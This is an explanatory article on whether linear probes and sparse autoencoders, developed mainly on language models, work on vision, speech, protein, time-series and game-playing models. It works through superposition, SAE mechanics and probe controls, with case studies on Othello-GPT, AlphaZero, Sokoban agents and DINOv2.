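# Do interpretability tools built for language models work on vision, audio, protein, time-series and reinforcement learning models?

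## What the tools do and what they assume

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose how a network learns, but training sets its millions or billions of weights, which come without labels. To find out whether a network represents a dog, a rising trend or a protein's binding site, researchers have to search the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Two tools are now the main ones for this search. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tests for a concept the researcher has picked beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks the numbers up into a large set of recurring parts, and the researcher then works out what each part responds to.

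Researchers refined both tools mainly on language models, and over the past few years they have applied them to models of images, sound, proteins, time series and games, with mixed results. Some of the failures probably reflect how non-text models work, but others come from flaws in the tools that went unnoticed in work on text. Telling the two apart requires a fairly exact understanding of what each tool computes and assumes.

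### Activations and positions

Most of the models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into pieces and computes, at every layer, one vector of numbers for each piece. The piece is a *position* and the vector is an *activation*. In a language model the positions are words or fragments of words. In other models they vary a good deal:

- DINOv2 is a vision model that learned from unlabelled pictures, and its positions are square patches of the image. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, worked with a version that turns each picture into 261 positions of 768 numbers each. A few of the 261 are extra slots that correspond to no patch.
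- In the speech models Whisper and HuBERT a position is a frame, meaning a short slice of sound. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on the frames at every layer of both models' encoders.
- ESM-2 is a protein model that learns by guessing hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Each amino-acid residue is one position. The small version that *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines has six layers and 320 numbers per residue.
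- PatchTST forecasts time series. Its positions are short segments of a single variable, and Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, index each activation by the variable and by the segment's place in time.
- The chess network Leela treats each of the 64 squares as one position, a fact on which *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) builds its whole analysis. A later study of the same network, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), gives its size as 15 layers with 768 numbers per square.

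Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prisma* that text is made of discrete units from a fixed vocabulary, while image patches are continuous and have no such vocabulary. Vision models are also seldom trained to predict the next token, so a researcher cannot simply look up which word an internal vector makes more likely.

A *concept* is a property of the input that people can state. Games allow unusually precise concepts. For a model that plays Othello, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) defines a yes-or-no concept for each combination of a square and its possible content (mine, blank or theirs, from the point of view of the player to move), which makes 192 concepts on an 8 × 8 board. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units that people have no words for, which a protein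 model may well contain.

### The linear probe

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the trained model on labelled inputs, records the activation h at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from h. The model's weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes a score w·h + b and predicts yes when the score is above zero. For several classes, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses softmax(Wh + b), which turns one score per class into probabilities. If the concept is a quantity, such as the slope of a curve, the researcher uses linear regression instead. Fitting a softmax probe is a convex problem with no suboptimal local minima, so poor performance seldom means that the fitting procedure failed to find the best linear rule. A probe with too many inputs for its training data can still overfit.

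Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. No layer can contain more information about the label than the input does, since the network computes each layer from the one before. Yet when they attached probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error on ImageNet photographs fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block, because the later layers arrange the information so that a linear classifier can use it more easily. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal printout of image data. The printout contains more information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

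A failed probe is weak evidence that the concept is missing. Success doesn't by itself show that the model learned the concept in training, because random layers can also make a probe more accurate. In a small, untrained digit classifier, they cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Superposition

A probe is useful only to someone who already knows what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that simpler methods often beat SAEs when the concept is known in advance, and that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to specify.

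Inspecting a network's *neurons* (the individual coordinates of an activation) one at a time is often a poor way to find unknown concepts, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial input properties, of varying importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%,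 it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a property that is active at strength 1 also produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. The false reading on the two far corners is −0.81, which the network's nonlinearity removes by cutting off negative values. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. If properties are rarely active together, interference does little harm, and the network can represent five properties instead of two. This advantage grows quickly with the number of dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially. Each neuron in such a layer overlaps with many concept directions, so one would expect polysemantic neurons.

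It is less certain that large networks use superposition. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear what would generalise from their toy models, and four years later Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. SAE-like methods can also find interpretable directions without it, so an SAE that works does not show that a network uses superposition.

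### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE is a small separate network that a researcher trains, without labels, on the activations from one layer of the model under study. The version now in common use comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). Its input is an activation x with d numbers.

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from x and multiplies the result by a learned matrix E. This gives n scores, where n is usually much larger than d.
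2. The TopK rule keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by a learned direction, adds the results together and adds b back. The sum is the rebuilt activation x̂.
4. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offset so that the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² becomes small across a great many activations.

The SAE computes z = TopK(E(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b, where the columns of D are the directions. The *dictionary* is the full set of directions. A *feature* is one of those directions together with the number in z that gives its strength. The *sparsity*, or L0, is the number of features active at one position, and the *reconstruction error* is the part of x that the SAE fails to rebuild.

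In a small example, the activation is x = (3, 4.5, 6), the dictionary contains five directions, k is 2 and the offset is zero. For simplicity, the encoder multiplies x by each direction.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.3 | 0 |

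The decoder computes 6.0 × (0, 0, 1) + 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.24, 4.32, 6). The squared error is 0.09, compared with a squared length of 65.25 for x. Keeping only the two largest raw neuron values would have dropped the 3 and given a squared error of 9.

Raising k to 3 makes this SAE worse. Feature 2 is included again with its score of 4.5, although feature 4 already accounts for most of that score, and the second number of the rebuilt vector rises to 8.82. An encoder that only multiplies the input by the directions counts overlapping features twice. Gao and colleagues start training with such an encoder, but training can then make the encoder and decoder differ.

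Other versions differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The older approach uses a loss penalty proportional to the sum of the scores instead of the TopK rule. As a side effect, this shrinks every score towards zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n positions, so k becomes an average and complex positions can use more features than simple ones. Both Aparin and colleagues and Fel and colleagues use this variant.

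Dictionary size and k vary between studies. *InterPLM* (2024) expanded the 320 numbers of ESM-2 into 10,240 features, and Fel and colleagues expanded DINOv2's 768 into 32,000, with k = 8. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) trains its SAE on a much larger protein model and keeps exactly 64 of 16,384 features at every residue. Aparin and colleagues settled on k = 50 for sound. Researchers choose these settings, which don't measure how many concepts a residue or a patch involves.

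### Ablation and steering

Researchers intervene on a model's activations to test whether it uses a concept, which neither a good probe nor a small reconstruction error can show. *Ablation* sets a feature to zero during a run to see what changes in the output. *Steering* increases the activation along a direction to push the output a chosen way. In the worked example, ablating feature 4 leaves (0, 0, 6), and steering it from 5.4 to 10 gives (6, 8, 6). The model then continues its run from the edited activation.

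The rebuilt activation differs from the original even before anyone edits it, so a change in the output may come from the SAE's reconstruction error rather than the edit. Liu and Xie therefore compare two rebuilt activations, one with the feature and one without, and measure how much worse the forecast becomes. As a separate control, they subtract the feature's contribution directly from the original activation. Aparin and colleagues steer by adding a chosen vector, scaled by a strength α, to the feature values and then decoding. They use this to reduce Whisper's false detections of speech in clips that contain none.

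### Tools that began with images

Neither tool started with text. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, cut patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes. They then searched for 192 patterns that could rebuild any patch using only a few at a time. To find them, they minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. An SAE with a sparsity penalty minimises much the same thing. The resulting patterns were mostly short, oriented edges at different scales, much like the stimuli to which simple cells in the visual cortex respond. The follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on codes with more patterns than input dimensions, which SAEs usually have too.

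The 1996 method solved a small optimisation problem for every patch. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) replaced that step with one multiplication and kept only the k largest results. They tried this on handwritten digits, photographs of toys and patches of natural images, and found that k affects which features the model learns as well as how many are active. The digit features were small local fragments at k = 100 and longer strokes at k = 40. Alain and Bengio also ran their first probes on image classifiers.

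From about 2023 researchers applied the same method to the activations of language models, and by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, it had been used on models with billions of parameters. Software for language models has since influenced vision tools. Joseph and colleagues, for example, built their vision toolkit on the naming conventions of a language-model library. Part of the "transfer" from text is therefore a return to vision, but the method is now applied to a model's activations instead of pixels. In 1996 anyone could look at a learned pattern and see an edge, whereas a direction in a middle layer of DINOv2 is not an image and can't be interpreted just by looking at it.

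### What the tools take for granted

The claim that a probe or an SAE has found a concept in a model depends on some or all of eight assumptions. A few are part of the formulas, and the rest come from how people interpret the results.

- A linear formula can recover the concept. A probe has nothing except w·h + b to work with.
- The concept is one direction. The decoder gives each feature a single column, so a concept that lies on a curve, as an angle lies on a circle, has no single feature to match it.
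- Few concepts are active at once. The researcher fixes k, or an average k, and the true number may be much higher.
- Each feature has one meaning, or in the usual term is *monosemantic*. The training loss covers reconstruction and sparsity and has no term for meaning, so this is a hope and not a constraint.
- The concept sits at single positions. An SAE normally receives activations one at a time. *InterPLM* shuffled the residues of a thousand proteins together before training, which discards all knowledge of which residues were neighbours.
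- People can name the feature. With text they can read the sentences that activate it, or, as Peng and colleagues describe, have a language model compare texts that activate it strongly with texts that do not. Few people can glance at two stretches of amino acids and see what they share.
- The model uses the feature. Only an intervention such as ablation bears on this.
- A second training run finds the feature again. Ordinary SAEs can produce inconsistent dictionaries from one run to the next, which is why Fel and colleagues restrict the directions theirs may learn.

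A probe depends on fewer of these assumptions than an SAE does. The researcher names the concept in advance, and the probe does not depend on how many other concepts are active. It still needs a linear formula, and the researcher still has to choose which positions to use as input. The assumptions about directions and sparsity together form the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation in some settings and not as a general law.

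### Three explanations for a failure

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a protein model and finds no feature for binding sites. The model may lack the concept, or it may represent the concept in a form that the SAE cannot express. The researcher may also have trained or scored the SAE badly.

Absence is the hardest of these to establish, because a better method might always find the concept. It becomes plausible when more flexible methods also find nothing and the model's output does not depend on the concept. If the output does depend on it, the model must represent it somewhere. Evidence that the concept is represented in a different form typically comes from a nonlinear classifier that succeeds where a linear one fails, although a sufficiently powerful classifier may be computing the concept from other information in the activation.

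Bad training is common and sometimes severe. A *dead feature* never becomes active on any input, so a concept whose feature died in training looks the same as one the model never had. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features could die without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with them. Makhzani and Frey had earlier found a similar problem with handwritten digits. When they fixed k at 15 from the start, some hidden units received all the training and the others never adjusted. They avoided this by starting at k = 100 and gradually lowering it.

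Scoring can mislead just as much. A popular measure replaces the activation with its rebuilt version and gives the share of the model's performance that remains, on a scale where zeroing out the whole activation scores 0%. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure, but by another of their measures, the same SAE left GPT-4 performing like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Zeroing out a whole layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. *From States to Dynamics* uses the same baseline for its Othello model. An SAE can also have low reconstruction error without revealing any structure. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction.

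When an SAE has no feature for a property, researchers can sometimes rule out in advance that the model's activations lack that property. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained SAEs on chess and Othello models at a layer where linear probes already classified many properties of the board accurately. If an SAE has no feature for one of those properties, researchers can start by looking for the fault in the SAE.

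## Concepts that a linear probe can read

When a linear probe scores 95% on new inputs, some weighted sum of the activation's numbers predicts the concept. Researchers often conclude that the model "represents" the concept, but that word covers three different claims.

- The concept is *linearly readable*. Some w and b exist for which w·h + b predicts the label on inputs that the probe did not train on.
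- The model *stores it linearly*. The model's own layers compute the concept and write it along a direction, so the probe only has to read it off and does not assemble it from other information.
- The model *uses it*. Moving the activation along that direction changes the output in the way the concept implies.

A linear probe can read some concepts that the model did not compute. For example, the number of pawns on a chessboard is a sum over squares, so a probe can compute it from the raw board or from any layer that keeps a copy of the board. A model may also compute a concept that no later layer uses.

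### Checking a probe

The easiest check is to run the same probe on an *untrained network*, which has the same layers but random weights. Random layers spread the input over more numbers, which alone can help a linear classifier, so the probe has to be more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained one.

Training a probe on *shuffled labels* tests the probe rather than the network. One layer of the chess program AlphaZero holds 16,384 numbers, so a probe can easily memorise its training set. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) therefore also trained probes to predict random numbers. If a probe predicts these well on test inputs, its set-up is faulty. For example, the training set may contain near-copies of the test inputs.

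A probe on the raw input gives a baseline for measuring what the network adds. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline to compare driving policies. One policy received five time steps of traffic and another received only one, so comparing plain probe accuracy would have been misleading. The probes predicted where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later, and the paper reports their gain over a probe on the raw input. For the policy trained by copying human drivers, more training data raised this gain mainly in easy cases such as driving straight, and the gain stayed much smaller for turns.

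None of these controls rules out a confounder, which is another concept that tends to occur with the labelled one. For example, a probe for "the opponent's queen can be captured" might be reading how exposed the opponent's pieces are in general. An *intervention*, which edits the activation along the probe's direction, helps with this problem. It is also the only one of the four checks that gives evidence about whether the model uses what the probe reads. A negative result is hard to interpret, because the edit may produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes.

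### Othello: black and white, or mine and theirs

Othello is played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the whole line flips to that player's color. One move can change squares far away, so the current board can't be read directly from a list of moves and has to be computed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model predicts a legal next move from a list of earlier moves, without being given the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second copy trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions just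 0.02% of the time.

Linear probes trained on Othello-GPT to classify each square as black, white or empty never got below a 20% error rate. The best linear probe on an untrained network had an error rate of 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little. A probe with one hidden layer reached 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. These results suggested that Othello-GPT had learned the board but stored it in a non-linear form.

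In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same network but changed each disc's label from black or white to "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player to move.

| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 98.7% |
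| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures for the new labels, from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones.

The linear black-or-white probes scored 75%, but they had learned almost nothing about colour. About 53% of squares are empty, and which squares are empty is a linear function of the moves played. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed black or white at random for the rest would score about 76%.

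The reason is that colour depends on two things together, who owns the disc and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Theirs | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Theirs | Black |

This is an exclusive-or. If m is 1 for mine and −1 for theirs, and t is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, a linear readout computes a score αm + βt + b, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require α + β + b > 0 and −α − β + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The two white cases require −α + β + b < 0 and α − β + b < 0, which similarly gives b < 0, so no choice of α, β and b works. On a graph of m against t, the black cases are at two opposite corners of a square and the white cases are at the other two, so no straight line separates them.

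A probe with a hidden layer can read colour. The sum m + t is 2 or −2 for black discs and 0 for white ones, so two hidden units, one for each sign, can tell them apart. Nanda suggests in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the earlier non-linear probes learned something like this. The probe, not the model, was computing colour. Othello-GPT evidently doesn't compute the exclusive-or itself, and doing so would help it little, since the rules are the same for both players. Another model could in principle compute it and give colour its own direction, which a linear probe would find.

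Nanda found the new labels by looking at individual neurons, some of which responded to a pattern of colours on odd moves and to the reverse pattern on even moves. A linear probe trained only on one player's moves was almost perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once he flipped its answers. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both Othello papers, had expected a truly non-linear one.

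One of the controls is weaker than it seems. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network scored about 35%, but always answering "empty" would score 53%, so the probe probably failed to train. The interventions are stronger evidence for the new labels than this control is.

The researchers picked 1,000 positions, edited the activations as if one square had changed, and checked whether the model's top moves were the legal ones on the altered board. Without an edit, the moves contained an average of 2.72 errors relative to that board. Li and colleagues had reduced this to 0.12 by adjusting the activations step by step until their non-linear probe's output matched the new board. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 just by adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.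 These results support the claims that ownership is readable, that the model stores it along a direction, and that the model's predictions depend on it.

Othello-GPT doesn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves, though. From about the middle of the game, it often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can recover the whole board. Editing the board still changes its moves in those late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model relies partly on simpler rules when few squares are left.

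The first probes failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong concept, even though the model had the information and a linear probe could read it. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. Whether a concept is "linear" also depends partly on how people define it. In their example, a physics model stores the square of the distance between two objects, which Newton's law of gravity uses. This can be described as either a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

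### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it cannot have picked up human concepts from human games. The problem of colour doesn't arise either, because its designers in effect built "mine" and "theirs" into the input format. The input marks the pieces of the player to move separately from the opponent's and shows the board from that player's side.

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that separately scores features such as king safety, mobility and threats, and wrote another 116 themselves, including pins, forks and details of pawn structure. For every concept they fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the 16,384 weights to zero. They repeated this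 for each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points during training. They evaluated the probes for numerical concepts using r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

Early in training, a linear probe could hardly read Stockfish's total score from the chess network's activations. From 64,000 training steps onward, the probe's r² was above 0.75 after ten blocks. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move became steadily easier to read in later blocks. A linear formula can't easily work this out from a list of piece locations, so the network must be computing some of the opponent's possible replies. The comparison across training steps serves as a control, as an untrained network would. A second training run gave very similar results.

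In well-trained networks, probe accuracy for threats and for the difference in piece counts peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks either use the information and discard it or encode it non-linearly. A linear probe can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone who probed only the last block might wrongly conclude that the network ignored threats.

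The probe itself probably caused some of the low scores. If the network marks a capturable queen at whichever square the queen stands on, a complete readout needs a weight for each of the 64 squares, but the probe's penalty on weights may keep only those for the squares where queens are most often in danger. Then r² would fall short of 1 even though the network holds all the information. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty also lowered the scores for concepts involving pawns, which were the lowest, because the board has more pawns than any other kind of piece.

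Other errors arose only because the labels came from Stockfish, which evaluates positions differently from AlphaZero. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off, it was too favourable to White in 12, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead in the middle of an exchange, so its formula doesn't need to account for the capture. AlphaZero searches differently, so its network has to account for more of what comes next.

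McGrath and colleagues showed that many human concepts become readable as AlphaZero trains, and they describe their evidence as correlational. Because they did not edit any activations, it doesn't show which of these concepts affect AlphaZero's moves.

### A plan in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the game well. The agent is "model-free", meaning it was given no simulator of the game for trying out moves. Each of its three recurrent layers has a memory laid out like the 8 × 8 board, with 32 numbers per square. The agent runs three rounds of computation before every move.

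If the agent plans, its activations should contain information about moves it has not made yet. Bush and colleagues therefore defined two concepts for every square:

- *Agent approach direction*: the direction in which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Each concept has five possible values, and the labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode. The smallest probe reads only the 32 numbers at one square and has 160 weights, far too few to solve the level by itself. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation.

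The probes on the agent's memory did far better than the baseline at all three layers. When Bush and colleagues gave the probes the surrounding 3 × 3 squares as input, the baseline improved considerably but the probe on the memory hardly changed. The agent seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns, which makes the plan easier to probe. Other models may not store information this way.

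An agent with fixed habits would also be predictable, so a probe that reads an agent's future moves doesn't show that it plans. To see how the predictions develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation while the board stayed the same. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those rounds. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed several paths at once, growing forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels the agent first laid out an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one.

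The researchers then overwrote the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and added the direction leading into the long route at the start of that route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

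| What the edit redirected | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's walk | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's walk | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The trained vectors still did much better, most clearly at the last layer. The timing of the plan's appearance in training is also consistent with the agent using it. Over the first 50 million training steps, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once a probe could read the two concepts.

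A parallel study of a very similar agent found weaker evidence that the agent uses the concepts a probe can read. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) intervened on difficult levels from a standard collection and measured how often the agent acted as intended. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

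| Concept | Probe accuracy (F1) | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

A probe can read the next box slightly better than the agent's direction, but editing either one has very little effect. The agent's movements may simply follow from its plan for the boxes. The choice of levels also affects the results. Bush and colleagues built levels with two workable routes and edited several squares along the route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time, which left the old plan in place everywhere else, and many of the moves they tried to induce would have trapped a box. When they counted a box intervention as successful if it worked for any alternative direction that avoided an obvious trap, the success rate rose to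 82.5%.

Both groups conclude that the agent has a plan and acts on it, but they disagree about how it chooses one. Bush and colleagues think it runs a search that weighs alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues probed for a representation of how good each plan is and did not find one, though the probe may have missed a representation that exists. They conclude, with low confidence, that there is no explicit search. Later work on the agent's individual channels describes the mechanism in more detail.

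### Seven concepts in time series

Unlike a board game, whose true state anyone can check, a series of electricity prices doesn't come with a correct label for its trend, so researchers generate artificial series from known formulas. In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) used such series to study Chronos and MOMENT, two transformers pretrained on large collections of time series.

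| Concept | How they generate the series | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | φ times the previous value, plus noise | φ |
| Trend | A straight line βt, plus noise | Slope β |
| Level shift | Noise that jumps by Δ at time τ | Δ and τ |
| Random walk | The previous value plus a drift μ, plus noise | μ |
| Variance shift | Noise whose spread changes at time τ | τ |
| Spectral | A sum of sine waves, plus noise | Frequency |
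| Time-warped wave | A sine wave stretched and squeezed in time, plus noise | Frequency |

In a test of the time-series models Chronos and MOMENT, a linear regression predicted each concept's parameter from a layer's activations, pooled into a single vector per series. Errors were low for AR(1), trend and level shift. Most concepts were about as readable at the second layer as at any later one, but variance shifts kept getting easier to read with depth. Spectral and time-warping parameters were the hardest to read. Chronos did better than MOMENT on every concept.

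The study describes no untrained-network or raw-input baseline, and for some of these concepts that matters a lot. The slope of a fitted line is a weighted sum of the values in a series, with negative weights on the early values and positive ones on the late values. A linear probe could therefore get a good deal of the trend from the raw series, with no model involved. Frequency is different. Each sine wave starts at a random point in its cycle, so at any given moment the average value is zero whatever the frequency, and no weighted sum of the raw values is correlated with it. The same holds for φ in AR(1). A readable φ is thus better evidence of work by the model than a readable trend is. Part of the gap between easy and hard concepts may come from the formulas and not from Chronos or MOMENT. (The starting point of a wave is also an angle, which no single direction can capture.)

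Real series mix several patterns, and Pandey and colleagues report two results on mixed series that seem to conflict. They found that probes trained on single concepts made larger errors on mixed series, which they interpret as interference between concepts. But when they added the vectors for two single-concept series, the sum had a cosine similarity close to 1.0 with the vector for the mixed series at most layers, as if the concepts combined almost perfectly.

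A cosine near 1.0 is weak evidence, because activations from one layer often share a large component, whatever the input. Suppose the average activation has length 10, and each of two concepts adds its own vector of length 1, at right angles to the average and to the other concept's vector. The activations for the two concepts then have a cosine of about 0.99, even though the vectors the concepts add have a cosine of 0.

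- If the mixed series adds exactly the sum of the two concept vectors, the cosine is 0.998.
- If it adds an unrelated vector of length 1, at right angles to both, the cosine is 0.993.
- If it adds the exact opposite of the sum, the cosine is still 0.978.

Subtracting the average activation first gives cosines of 1, 0 and −1. Pandey and colleagues don't describe such a step, so their cosines could be high even if the concepts did not combine. The size of the shared component in Chronos remains to be checked. One pair, spectral with level shift, did stand out on a second, distance-based measure.

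The rising probe errors are also ambiguous. A probe trained only on pure trends hasn't been trained to ignore sine waves. If its weights w overlap with the direction for sine waves, the sine wave in a mixed series adds an error to the slope estimate, even if the model combines the two perfectly. A new probe trained on mixed series would show whether the slope is still readable. Both results could occur whether or not the model keeps the concepts cleanly separated.

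Subtracting one group's activations from another's avoids the problem of the shared component, because whatever the groups have in common cancels out. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) computed the median activation for sine waves and subtracted the median for series without a wave. Adding the resulting vector while MOMENT or Chronos processes a flat series steers the output toward a periodic one. This intervention gives better evidence than a cosine similarity about whether the model uses the direction, but it tests only the presence of a wave, a much cruder concept than frequency.

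### Speech sounds and image depth

In speech, the main danger is confounding. A linear probe can often tell which word a speaker is saying from HuBERT's activations, but it might be recognising a few of the word's phonemes (its individual sounds) and guessing the rest. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) tests this by removing from each activation the part that a linear formula can predict from the phoneme labels. This made phonemes much harder for a linear probe to read.

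Recognition of words with three to six phonemes also dropped substantially, but in some layers it stayed well above the accuracy of guessing. Guessing the most common word of the right length is correct 14.9% of the time for three-phoneme words and at most 0.4% of the time for longer ones. Guessing the most common word that fits a sequence of three phonemes is correct 50.3% of the time. Results were similar for wav2vec 2.0, another model that learns from unlabelled speech. The separation is imperfect because some phoneme information survived the removal. Still, phonemes were about equally readable across the middle layers, while the readability of words varied, which suggests that the two probes rely on different information.

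In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes can recover depth, the distance from the camera to each point in an indoor photograph. They compared DINOv2 with two other vision transformers, MAE and iBOT, of the same design and size, so differences between the models should come mostly from training. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and iBOT combines that method with one closer to DINOv2's.

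The researchers used three probes. The first is linear and processes each patch separately. The second also processes each patch separately but has a hidden layer. The third is a larger decoder that can combine information from across the image. Each score is the share of depth estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| Model | Linear | Hidden layer, one patch | Decoder, whole image |
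|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| iBOT | 82.0% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 60.3% | 63.9% | 70.2% |

A linear probe gets nearly as much depth information from DINOv2 as the large decoder does. MAE gains ten points from the better probes, mostly because they combine patches, so some of its depth information is probably in a form that a linear probe on one patch can't read. iBOT scores well below DINOv2 on the linear probe, and the larger decoder adds the same 3.3 points to both. iBOT's activations therefore probably contain less information about depth, since the decoder should have closed some of the gap if the information were there but hard for a linear probe to read. The decoder can work out some depth by itself, so a score for it on an untrained network would make this conclusion firmer.

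As in AlphaZero, some concepts are easiest to read before the last layer. In DINOv2, which has 24 layers, surface orientation was most readable at layer 18, depth at layer 21, and object type at the last layer.

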